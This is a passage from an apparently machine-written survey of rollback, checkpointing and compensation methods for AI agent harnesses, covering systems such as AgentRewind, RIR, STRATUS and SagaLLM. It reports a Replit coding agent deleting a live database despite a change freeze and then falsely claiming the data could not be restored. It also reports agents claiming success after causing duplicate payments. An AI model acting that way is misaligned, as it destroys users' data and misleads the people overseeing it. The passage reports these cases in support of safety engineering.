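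Crab reduces the number of snapshots instead. Wu and colleagues found that more than 75% of an agent's turns changed nothing that a recovery would need, for example because the agent only read a file. The harness can't reliably identify these turns from the commands, since a command that runs a script doesn't show whether the script changes anything. Crab therefore monitors activity in the operating system and saves the files, the processes, both or neither.

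This matters most when many agents share a machine. Saving 64 processes of 1 GB each at the same time took 47 seconds, while file snapshots took at most about 22 milliseconds even under heavy use. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, taking a full snapshot after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab recovered correctly from every crash in the tests, and its running times were within 1.9% of those without crashes or snapshots.

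Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, can also undo changes in a remote database. Before the agent changes a row, Planarian saves the old values so that a rollback can put them back. For local processes, CRIU normally has to save everything again after each restore, whereas Planarian saves only what has changed. This made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times faster in a test with 8 GB of memory.

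When Planarian took a snapshot after every action, it added about 1% to the running time of command-line tasks and less than 3% to that of software-configuration tasks. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. Managing a sandbox and a remote database together added 3%. These overheads are not directly comparable with those of DeltaBox and Crab because the workloads and rollback frequency differed.

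Guo and colleagues also let an agent return to earlier states in a Mario game. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much as an agent without snapshots. Taking snapshots without allowing rollback also raised the score, possibly by changing the game's timing, so part of the gain did not come from rollback.

Restoring a sandbox snapshot does not change anything outside the sandbox, so it cannot undo an authorisation or a request that the agent has already sent (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*).

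### Undoing through ordinary actions

On a user's desktop, the harness may have no snapshot and no way to reset the environment. The agent then has to reverse its own actions, as BEAP-Agent does, for instance by closing windows, using a program's undo command or deleting the files it created.

It is also hard to tell whether the agent has actually returned to the earlier state, because two states can look identical on the screen and still differ, for example in a hidden configuration file. Bang and colleagues' test, described earlier, therefore requires both a matching screen and a successful replay of the rest of the original run. Under the replay condition, two states count as the same if the same later actions have the same results in both.

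The two conditions catch different errors. When only one of them held, the combined test reported a failure, and human judges agreed 81% of the time. The test can still miss damage that affects neither the remaining actions nor the benchmark's check of the final result, such as the loss of an unrelated file.

When the researchers led agents off course on OSWorld and gave no instruction to go back, the agents restored the earlier state this often:

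| Agent | Within 2 steps | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

For the first three agents, the rate falls when they have more steps. Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that more time does not help agents recover. Another plausible explanation is that agents continue the task after fixing their mistake, so they have already left the earlier state by the time of the test.

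Explicit instructions to return raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, improved much less than the general-purpose models. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back.

To measure the value of a perfect return, one experiment took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and used replay to put the agent back in an earlier state. It compared four starting points: the beginning of the task, the step just before the error, a random step before the error and a step chosen by a language model. With up to five attempts per task, all three later starting points led to more successes than a restart, though the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. Even a random step before the error beat a restart, so the benefit may depend more on keeping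 good work than on the exact restore point.

The gains were smaller when agents had to return to the earlier state themselves. A language model watched for errors and chose the restore point, and the agent then tried to reach it with mouse and keyboard. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Each setting was run only twice, and most of these differences are within the variation between runs, but whether each agent improved or got worse is consistent with its ability to return to an earlier state.

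An inaccurate return can also mislead an agent about where it is. In one case, the agent was supposed to select some text and then align it. After the return, the mouse pointer was over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent scrolled as if the menu were still open.

If a snapshot exists, it makes sense to give the agent a command that restores it. In Wu and colleagues' case studies with Crab, agents with such a command finished up to 29% faster than when they had to clean up with shell commands, and used 36% fewer tokens to go back.

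## What if an action cannot be undone?

Restoring a snapshot cannot take back an email that someone has already read. Dokme and colleagues found that some mistakes are impossible to correct as soon as the agent has made them. With such actions, the harness has to prevent the mistake or offset it afterwards.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

Two papers from 2026 sort an agent's actions by how far they can be reversed. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang) uses four classes, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi) uses five, numbered R0 to R4. The last column of the table is based on the policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest.

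| Kind of action | Names in the two papers | Example | Before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | Idempotent; R0 | Reading a file | Go ahead |
| Exactly reversible | Reversible; R1 | Editing a private file | Save the earlier state, go ahead and tell the user afterwards |
| Reversible only by compensation | Compensable; R2 | Booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
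| Hard to recover | No separate class; R3 | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Irreversible; R4 | Deleting the only copy of some data | Never go ahead without explicit permission |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing. In computing, the word usually describes an action that has the same effect whether it happens once or several times, and such an action may change something the first time.

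The two papers also define exact reversal differently. Zhai and colleagues call an action reversible if another action cancels it exactly, as deleting a new file cancels creating it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and nobody outside has seen or used the changed state.

Because of the last condition, the papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify it as irreversible if it gives content to outsiders. A correction is probably enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked medical record, so the right class depends on what the email contains. The stricter class is the safer default, but the agent would then have to ask the user about many harmless emails.

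Restoring the exact earlier state can also erase work that someone else has done in the meantime. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased that person's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the three versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

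Real tools are hard to classify by reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving AI suggestions. His rating matched the draft for 75 tools and was more cautious for 67. A harness that relies on such labels should therefore treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible, as their system does by default.

### How a restored agent can pay twice

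Restoring the agent can make matters worse if its actions have changed something outside the checkpoint. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to transfer $500 to Bob:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm receipt. The reply is malformed, and the agent crashes.
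4. The harness restores the checkpoint, so the agent's context no longer contains the payment.
5. The agent makes up a different reference number and pays again. The bank treats this as a new transfer, and Bob now has $1,000.

Banks and other services use reference numbers to recognise repeated requests. An ordinary program sends the same request when it retries, but a language model writes the request again and may change it, even with its randomness setting at zero. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. Duplicate transfers occurred in all ten runs that included a restore to an earlier state and in none of the ten runs without a restore.

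They also surveyed problem reports for 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees an outside action will happen exactly once. Users had reported repeated emails with CrewAI and repeated charges with n8n, two tools for building automated workflows. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding does not undo effects on outside services.

To prevent this, the harness can give each intended action a stable request identifier, often called an idempotency key. A service that supports these keys carries out the action at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. The key has to survive the rollback, so the harness should store it in a log outside the checkpoint. It should write the log entry before sending the request, because a crash after sending but before logging would lose the key.

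In the example, the log would contain a $500 transfer to Bob and its reference number. When the restored agent tries to pay, the harness finds the entry and returns the recorded result. If the log doesn't show whether the payment went through, the harness resends the payment with the same reference number.

The harness still has to decide whether two requests have the same purpose. Zheng and colleagues propose that a language model compare them, ignoring details such as timestamps. If the recipient has changed, the harness blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built this system, and the model could misjudge a request, for example when a user does want to send Bob $500 twice.

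### When the agent doesn't know what happened

An agent can face the same problem without a rollback. If a payment request times out, either the request or the bank's reply may have been lost. Retrying is right if the request was lost, but leads to a double payment if only the reply was lost.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover from such faults. In the main experiment, a service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. Two small Llama models attempted 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database. They succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault. With it, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases where they could do the task. When the harness simply retried the request, 53.3% of runs ended with a duplicate effect.

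Newer models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21% and 22% of the cases they could otherwise solve. Sah and colleagues also varied when the fault occurred, using these two models and four of the workflows:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
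| Retry with a local log of changes | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the result, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying is safe if nothing has changed yet. If the change is complete, checking before retrying avoids most duplicates. A half-finished change is the hardest case because the agent has to repair it before continuing. In the cloud workflow, the check showed that the new service already existed, so the agent could skip that step and finish. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and the recovery method could not remove it.

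Idempotency keys helped little in these tests because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that supported them. When the researchers added support to all 12, recovery with Gemini and GLM rose from 33% to 97%, without duplicates. A log on the agent's side could not achieve this because it recorded that the agent had sent a request, but not whether the service had carried it out.

These low recovery rates partly reflect the harness, which repeated failed calls automatically. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) let the models decide what to do and told them to perform each action exactly once. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When Li added automatic retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

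Even a careful model can't resolve every case by checking. If the first request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, the agent retries, and both requests take effect. This happened in 56% of the strongest models' runs with delayed requests. Li also proves that the problem is unavoidable without keys or a known limit on the delay. To finish the task, the agent must eventually retry a lost request. If the request is only delayed but hasn't arrived by then, the agent can't tell that it wasn't lost, so it retries and causes a duplicate.

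Waiting longer helps only if delays are short. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to success in 99% of runs. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour led to success in 84% of runs, and runs took about 50 minutes on average. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, and the average run took 1.5 minutes. The user can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because in 90% of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

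### Compensation in reverse order

When an action has no exact inverse, a compensating action may still offset it. The usual way to organise this comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a sequence of steps in which each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If step j fails, the program runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

The order is reversed because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

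Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to language-model agents. Their example is a trip with five bookings:

1. A flight from San Francisco to Berlin
2. A hotel in Berlin
3. A train to Cologne
4. A hotel in Cologne
5. A flight home

Suppose the agent has made the first three bookings and the hotel in Cologne turns out to be full. A basic saga cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which others, so it can replan only the part the failure affects. The user approves the new plan before the agent books anything else. SagaLLM's records include confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines, which the agent needs to cancel a booking many steps later.

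Cancelling a flight may not fully undo the booking, because the airline may keep a fee. An agent can reduce such losses by checking that everything is available before it books anything, and by leaving the bookings that are hardest to cancel until last.

The evidence for SagaLLM concerns planning more than compensation. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four planning problems, with no real bookings. In one, a family had to replan Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. On its own, Claude 3.7 produced a plan that left the oven unattended and broke three other stated requirements, while GPT-o1's plan met them all. SagaLLM stored the requirements outside the conversation and had separate agents check the new plan. Chang and Geng report that this made its plans more consistent. The tests don't show how often cancellations would work on live services.

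An agent may also need to compensate for earlier actions because the user changes the instructions halfway through. Zhai and colleagues propose going back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. The harness undoes or compensates for everything after that point and keeps everything before it. On simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, this discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent compensated for everything and restarted. A language model rated the results almost equally, at 3.07 out of 5 for this method and 3.17 for restarting. Adding the new instructions and carrying on scored 2.78.

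The rule works less well for finding hidden mistakes, because it ignores conflicts with reversible actions. In the online shop example, the agent's mistake was a file edit, which is easy to reverse, so the rule would skip it even though every later step depended on it.

### An undo stack that keeps a system from getting worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents that repair failing cloud services. Any repair could make an outage worse, so STRATUS keeps a repair only if the service is at least as healthy afterwards as before. It measures the severity of a problem as

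μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of machines out of action, and the weights w are positive. A repair attempt then works as follows:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. For each change, the harness puts the earlier state of the affected component on a stack.
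3. If the severity is no higher than at the start, STRATUS keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, an undo agent works through the stack from the latest change to the earliest, and the repair agent tries a different plan.

Severity may rise during an attempt because a repair often has to stop something briefly. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the agent installs a faulty software version, severity rises from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the changes.

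STRATUS can roll back an attempt only if every change is reversible, so it refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. This precaution matters because the severity score covers only what the system monitors. If an agent deleted old customer records without triggering an alert, the score would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change. Undoing an attempt also can't help customers who lost service during it.

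The researchers tested the value of undoing on 13 simulated outages, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Outages repaired | Average time | Average price per outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Several attempts, without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, undoing each failed one | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless STRATUS first removed the effects of the failed attempt. The sample is small and the model is old, but the comparison is informative because both versions that retried used the same model. On a second benchmark, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 outages. Chen and colleagues warn that in eight of these problems, STRATUS benefited from simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, whereas real faults often persist.

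### The Replit database

An agent can also be wrong about whether it can undo something. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding agent of Replit, an online development service. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told it not to proceed without his approval.

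The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but this was false, and he recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed or overwritten the copy while trying to rebuild it. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and delete something because it wrongly assumes that a backup exists. The harness should therefore use its own list of checkpoints to determine whether a rollback is possible and, ideally, test a restore before any risky action.

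Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases protects live data better than an instruction does, because an agent without access to the data can't delete it even if it ignores the instruction.

### When is it worth asking first?

Asking the user before an irreversible action can prevent the mistake altogether, but the agent has to wait for an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of an agent's payments are wrong, that a user who checks them catches 80% of the errors, and that a wrong payment is lost for good. Asking before a $500 payment then saves an average of

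0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8.

Asking the user for approval is worthwhile if the interruption costs them less than the request saves. For a $5 payment the saving is 8 cents, so a budget approved in advance makes more sense. The saving also shrinks if users get so many requests that they stop reading them.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often an agent would have to ask the user, using 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their system would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. A simpler rule, based only on whether an action reads or writes, would have led to 1,895 questions, so the system's finer classes did not reduce interruptions. Asking only before high-severity actions would have led to 1,087 questions. Nobody answered the questions in this replay, so it doesn't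 show how many mistakes users would have caught.

Blocking such actions can harm the task more than asking. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that refuses any change it can't find a good enough way to undo. On simulated airline customer service, the system raised the average score of four of six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, it lowered the score of five of the six, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. A likely reason is that customers often ask for irreversible changes, which the system refuses. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much damage the system prevented.

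Asking a person seems most useful when the agent cannot reliably find out something that the person can. In Li's experiments, some services offered no way to check whether a request had taken effect. After a fault with one of these services, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs, and duplicates occurred in 13%. When the agents could check a service themselves, they seldom asked, and duplicates were more common, at 28% to 31%. The operator took 15 simulated minutes to answer, which is acceptable for an invoice but may be too long during an outage.

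The harness can often shorten the delay by letting the agent prepare several emails or payments, ask about them together, and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Postponing risky actions, as WebOperator does, also gives the agent more time to discover a mistake before it becomes permanent. When waiting would do damage, as in an outage, the agent can start with repairs that the harness can undo and ask only about the rest.

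## How do complete rollback systems work, and which parts matter?

AgentRewind and Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), both published in 2026, each combine error detection, the choice of a restore point, restoration and memory. AgentRewind leaves most of the decisions to the working agent, while RIR gives them to separate calls to the same model. Both papers report how much worse the agent did when parts were removed one at a time.

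### AgentRewind: the agent chooses where to return

Zhuang and colleagues save a checkpoint each time the model is about to choose its next action. The checkpoint consists of the messages the model sees at that moment and a copy of the working folder, which the harness records in a Git repository outside that folder. A typical rollback has four steps:

1. An outside check rejects the agent's work, and the feedback asks the agent to decide whether to repair it or go back.
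2. To go back, the agent first calls a tool that lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the model wrote, which tools it used and which files changed.
3. The agent names a checkpoint and writes a note to take back, for example about an assumption that turned out to be false.
4. The harness restores the folder and the messages, adds the notes from this and all earlier rollbacks, and lets the model continue.

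The harness restores the earlier messages from its log without rerunning the commands in them. If the agent sent an email at step 2 and later returns to step 5, the harness won't send the email again. But if the agent sent the email at step 7, the restored agent has no record of it and may send another unless the note mentions the first.

If the working folder is a Git repository, a rollback returns the files to their earlier contents but leaves the agent's later commits in the repository's history. This gap affects only two tasks in the main test.

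### MettleBench: tasks with many requirements

For that test, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench by rewriting tasks from five existing engineering benchmarks. Each of its 82 tasks has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, it learns only about the first unmet requirement, and it succeeds once it meets them all. The progress score is ℓ/n, where n is the number of requirements and ℓ is the number met before the first failure. An agent that fails only the third of ten requirements scores 2/10.

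Many of the tasks involve ordinary operations that destroy information. In one, the agent must remove leaked credentials from a repository's history and also recover colleagues' unfinished work, which survives only in old commits that no branch points to. Removing the credentials completely means deleting all such commits, so an agent that does this first destroys the work. It can then recover the work only by restoring an earlier copy. The benchmark therefore suits rollback well, although every task can also be solved without undoing anything.

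The researchers compared four strategies, running each three times:

| Strategy | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

GPT-5.4 succeeded 25.6 percentage points more often with AgentRewind than when it carried on, but restarting achieved about three fifths of that gain. With GPT-5.4 mini, the difference in success between AgentRewind and restarting could be due to chance. AgentRewind's advantage was modest on the tasks that took the fewest steps when the agent carried on, and much larger on longer ones. It also raised GPT-5.4's success rate in two other harnesses, from 58.5% to 81.7% in one and from 67.1% to 82.9% in the other.

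The results were closer on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that the researchers did not rewrite. Agents solved 78.7% of the tasks when they carried on, 70.8% when they restarted and 83.1% with AgentRewind. AgentRewind's lead over carrying on is four tasks, too few to rule out chance. Restarting did worse than carrying on, perhaps because losing good work outweighed the benefit of a clean environment.

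A more controlled experiment began with 50 runs that had failed when the agent carried on. The researchers copied each final state and continued it twice, once with rollback and once without. Both agents got the same account of the failure and were asked to try something different. The agent with rollback completed 15 of the 50 tasks (30%), and the agent without it completed 4 (8%). Because carrying on had already failed in all of these runs, the experiment measures how well rollback rescues a stuck agent, not how often an agent needs it.

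### The Astropy case

In one task that Zhuang and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the part of Astropy, an astronomy software library, that reads FITS image files. It then had to produce a catalogue covering the valid images and six deliberately malformed test files. The six files had to stay unchanged so that the repaired library could be tested on them.

The agent that carried on repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. The agent noticed and made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals. The agent ultimately met 9 of 10 requirements.

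The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library. It never met every requirement at once in 26 restarts. Some attempts damaged the test files again, while others left out a changelog entry or an item from the work record. The last attempt ended at 8/10.

With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the setting and reached 8/10. It then returned to the checkpoint just before it ran the catalogue program. This restored the six original files and kept the repairs, and the agent's note described what the wrong setting had done. The agent ran the program again with the right setting and reached 10/10.

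Rollback suits this case unusually well because the mistake destroyed data, it came late in the run, and the agent could tell which command had caused it. If the mistake had been in the first step, returning to just before it would have been the same as restarting.

### Outside validation and unlimited attempts

AgentRewind depends on the outside check to show that a run is stuck, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. On MettleBench, a program reports the first unmet requirement after every submission. All four strategies got this feedback, so it doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair. But an agent that plans a trip or writes a report usually has no such program, so it would have to rely on the weaker signals discussed earlier, and some of its rollbacks would be unnecessary.

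The researchers also set no overall limit on time, steps or tokens. A run failed only after five submissions in a row had failed at the same requirement, so an agent that kept failing at different requirements could continue for much longer. The strategies may therefore have used very different amounts of computation. A plot of success against the number of model and tool calls partly addresses this concern. Success levelled off early for agents that carried on but kept rising with AgentRewind, so extra steps alone would probably not have closed the gap. However, the number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because calls differ greatly in length.

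*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways of recovering from tool failures by the energy used per completed goal. Returning to the start of the interrupted turn had the lowest average excess energy use of the fixed methods tested. This method repeats at most one turn, whereas AgentRewind may discard dozens of steps, so the result doesn't show how much energy AgentRewind uses.

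### Removing one part of AgentRewind at a time

Zhuang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on MettleBench with incomplete versions of AgentRewind. The last two rows repeat results from the main test for comparison.

| Version | Success | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| No note | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% | 63.5% |
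| *Carrying on* | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| *Restarting* | 78.0% | 88.8% |

All three incomplete versions did worse than restarting, and two did worse than never going back at all.

Rolling back the context without restoring the files did the most damage. In the online shop example, the agent's context would end after step 3, but the folder would already contain a wrong configuration file and a script that backs up the wrong database. The agent would have no record of creating either, so it might never look for the script. If it had continued without rolling back, its context would still include those actions.

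Without a note, the agent returns to an earlier state with nothing to make it choose differently. The experiment probably made this worse by setting the model's randomness to zero, so the same context would usually lead to the same action. With some randomness, an agent without a note might sometimes take a better path by luck, so the note would matter somewhat less.

Keeping the old context did less harm but removed most of the benefit of going back. The agent still saw its failed actions and the conclusions it had drawn from them, even though the files no longer matched that history.

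### Can a warning replace restoring the context?

A harness that restores only the files could tell the agent that its earlier observations are out of date. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested this approach in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. They gave each agent a question and a folder of documents in which they had changed a fact needed for the answer. As soon as the agent had read the changed passage, the harness restored the original text. The files were now correct, but the agent's context still contained the false version. The agent could reread the file at any time. The table shows how many of 40 questions the agents answered correctly.

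| What the harness did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Warned that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent look at the change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Updated or removed the outdated passage | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The warning helped, but agents that received it still got between 9 and 17 questions wrong. Correcting the context worked every time. A harness could therefore repair only the outdated observations and keep the rest of the conversation, provided it knows which file each observation came from. The test was simple, with one kind of source and questions that depended directly on the changed passage.

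*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) found a similar pattern in conversations without tools. A simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the claim. Across 14 combinations of model and question set, asking the model to ignore the earlier claims, or to check its own answer, restored its normal behaviour in only two or three. Deleting the claims restored it in all 14, and replacing them with a neutral summary restored it in 11. The models were open ones with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models may be better at disregarding what they have read. Adding trusted evidence raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%, even with the false claims still in the context. If a harness can't remove a failed attempt from the context, a note that includes evidence is therefore likely to work better than telling the model to ignore the attempt.

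Parts of an abandoned branch can also survive outside the visible conversation, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists those that a complete rollback must clean up. The harness must remove the abandoned turns from the stored session history or mark them so that it can't reload them. It must also undo the agent's long-term memory entries that were not yet final. The model server may also hold cached calculations from the abandoned text, which can affect later answers unless the harness rebuilds or restores the cache.

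### Rewinding only the conversation

Some tools deliberately roll back only the conversation. The best-known example is D-Mail, in Moonshot AI's coding agent Kimi CLI. *Kimi CLI*, an outside developer's analysis of the source code, explains that the harness saves the conversation before every model call. The agent can then send a message to one of these checkpoints, and the harness cuts the conversation back to that point and inserts the message. Moonshot AI's *Agents and Subagents* lists D-Mail only for an experimental version of the agent.

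InstructorPHP, a toolkit for building agents in PHP, copies the idea, and its *Agent retrospective* gives an example. An agent has to list a project's five most recent open issues with a command it doesn't know. It reads long help pages and tries a few variants until one works. It then returns to the first checkpoint with a message that contains the right command. This clears the help text from its context. The agent only read information, so it has nothing else to restore.

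Once the agent has changed files, the same tool leaves it with an old context and new files, as in AgentRewind's worst incomplete version. InstructorPHP's documentation warns that file changes and calls to other services remain, and that the message has to account for them. *rewind*, a similar tool in another coding agent, does not restore file contents or Git state either, according to its documentation. The 43.9% success rate may understate how well such tools work, because a message can list the changed files. Zhuang and colleagues changed only the restoration setting in their experiment, so the agent probably wrote its notes expecting its files to be restored too.

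Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can restore files to an earlier state while leaving the conversation intact, which creates the mismatch between the two that Liu and colleagues studied. The coding tool Kiro also rolls back the conversation when it restores files, so that the agent's understanding matches them. It has a separate command for branching off only the conversation.

### What should the agent remember?

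AgentRewind's results suggest that the note matters almost as much as the files, but a note can also mislead the agent. Suppose an agent in a text game has to open a locked cellar. At step 4 it takes a brass key from a kitchen drawer, at step 5 it walks to the cellar, and at step 6 it finds that the key doesn't fit. It then returns to the state before step 4. The table shows what happens to five things it might have written down.

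| Note | After the rollback |
|---|---|
| "The key is in my bag." | False, because the key is back in the drawer |
| "I am at the cellar door." | False, because the agent is back in the kitchen |
| "At step 4, I found a brass key in the kitchen drawer." | True |
| "The brass key doesn't fit the cellar door." | True |
| "I have emailed the owner to ask for the right key." | True if the email went to a real mailbox |

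If the agent believes the first note, it may try the key on another door, get an error because it isn't carrying the key, and wrongly conclude that the door can't be opened. The fourth note is a lesson that saves the agent three steps.

The last note is a claim about the present, like the first two, but it remains true because the rollback didn't undo the email. The harness therefore has to remove claims about what it has restored and keep a record of what it could not restore. Without that record, the agent may send the email again, just as the restored agent in the earlier example paid Bob twice.

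RIR, developed by Yu and colleagues, builds this distinction into its memory, which has four parts:

- The objective of the task, which stays fixed
- Knowledge about the environment, such as where objects were, which options the agent has ruled out and what an action requires
- A history of what earlier attempts achieved and how
- An analysis of why the latest attempt failed

After a rollback, the harness adds new entries to the environment knowledge E and the history H, and replaces the failure analysis F:

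E⁺ = E ∪ ΔE, H⁺ = H ∪ ΔH, F⁺ = F_new.

None of the memory's four parts describes the agent's present situation, which the agent learns from the restored context. The instructions for writing the memory include the rule "Never claim the present". They also require each cause of failure to come with the conditions under which the action failed, because the agent might take "X does not work" to mean that X never works. No part covers effects outside the checkpoint, such as the email, so a harness for real services would need to add one.

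In one run, the agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet in a simulated house. It searched three cabinets, took a spray bottle from the third and put that on the toilet. The harness then returned the agent to the state before it opened the third cabinet. The memory still listed what was in all three cabinets, so the agent went to the countertop, found the soap bottle and finished the task.

The rules don't always work, because they depend on a language model to follow them. In the hand towel run described earlier, the memory listed the cloth as impossible to pick up but left out the condition that the agent's hand was full.

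A note can also be harmless but useless. In another run, the agent had to make red paper. It found the recipe, which was to mix paper and red paint, and later found the paint. But its first attempts to handle the paper failed, and the notes in memory listed the cause as a wrong name or method. Over 14 rollbacks, the agent tried 39 times to look at the paper or pick it up, using only two commands and two names for the paper. It read the recipe 13 times but never tried to mix anything. The new memory entries mostly restated old ones.

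### How RIR decides when and where to go back

In RIR, the working agent can request a rollback and give a reason, but a separate call to the same model, the reviewer, decides whether to grant it. The harness rejects a request without consulting the reviewer if the agent has done nothing since the last rollback, because going back again would change nothing.

Agents often don't notice that they are stuck, so the harness also schedules reviews of its own. After each review that lets the agent continue, the reviewer rates how urgent the next one is with a number ρ between 0 and 1. The number of steps until the next scheduled review is

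L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min).

Yu and colleagues set L_min to 4 and L_max to 8. If the reviewer sees no sign of trouble (ρ = 0), the next review comes after eight steps. At ρ = 0.5 it comes after six, and at ρ = 1 after four. The first review of a run comes after six steps.

The reviewer receives the run so far, the memory, and counts of repeated actions, ineffective actions and returns to earlier states. Before it attributes a failure to the plan, it must check whether the failed action only lacked a precondition that the agent can still satisfy. It must also let the agent continue if the only problem is the agent's false belief about something the memory already contradicts, because the memory survives a rollback and can correct the belief without one.

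In one run, an agent that had to read an old spreadsheet file tried one missing program after another, then repeated a command it had already run. During a scheduled review that the agent had not requested, the reviewer ordered a rollback. The agent then extracted the readable text directly from the file and answered correctly. None of the failed commands had changed anything, and Yu and colleagues note that the agent might have succeeded by switching methods without going back.

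Once the reviewer has approved a rollback, two more model calls run the two-stage search for a restore point described earlier. For each candidate, the model is given the number of times the harness has already returned there, so that it can avoid repeating a rollback that didn't help. In the hand-towel run, it misread these counts and chose a checkpoint with one earlier rollback because one was supposedly "lower" than zero. Six of the nine rollbacks in that run went to the same checkpoint.

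### Which parts of RIR matter?

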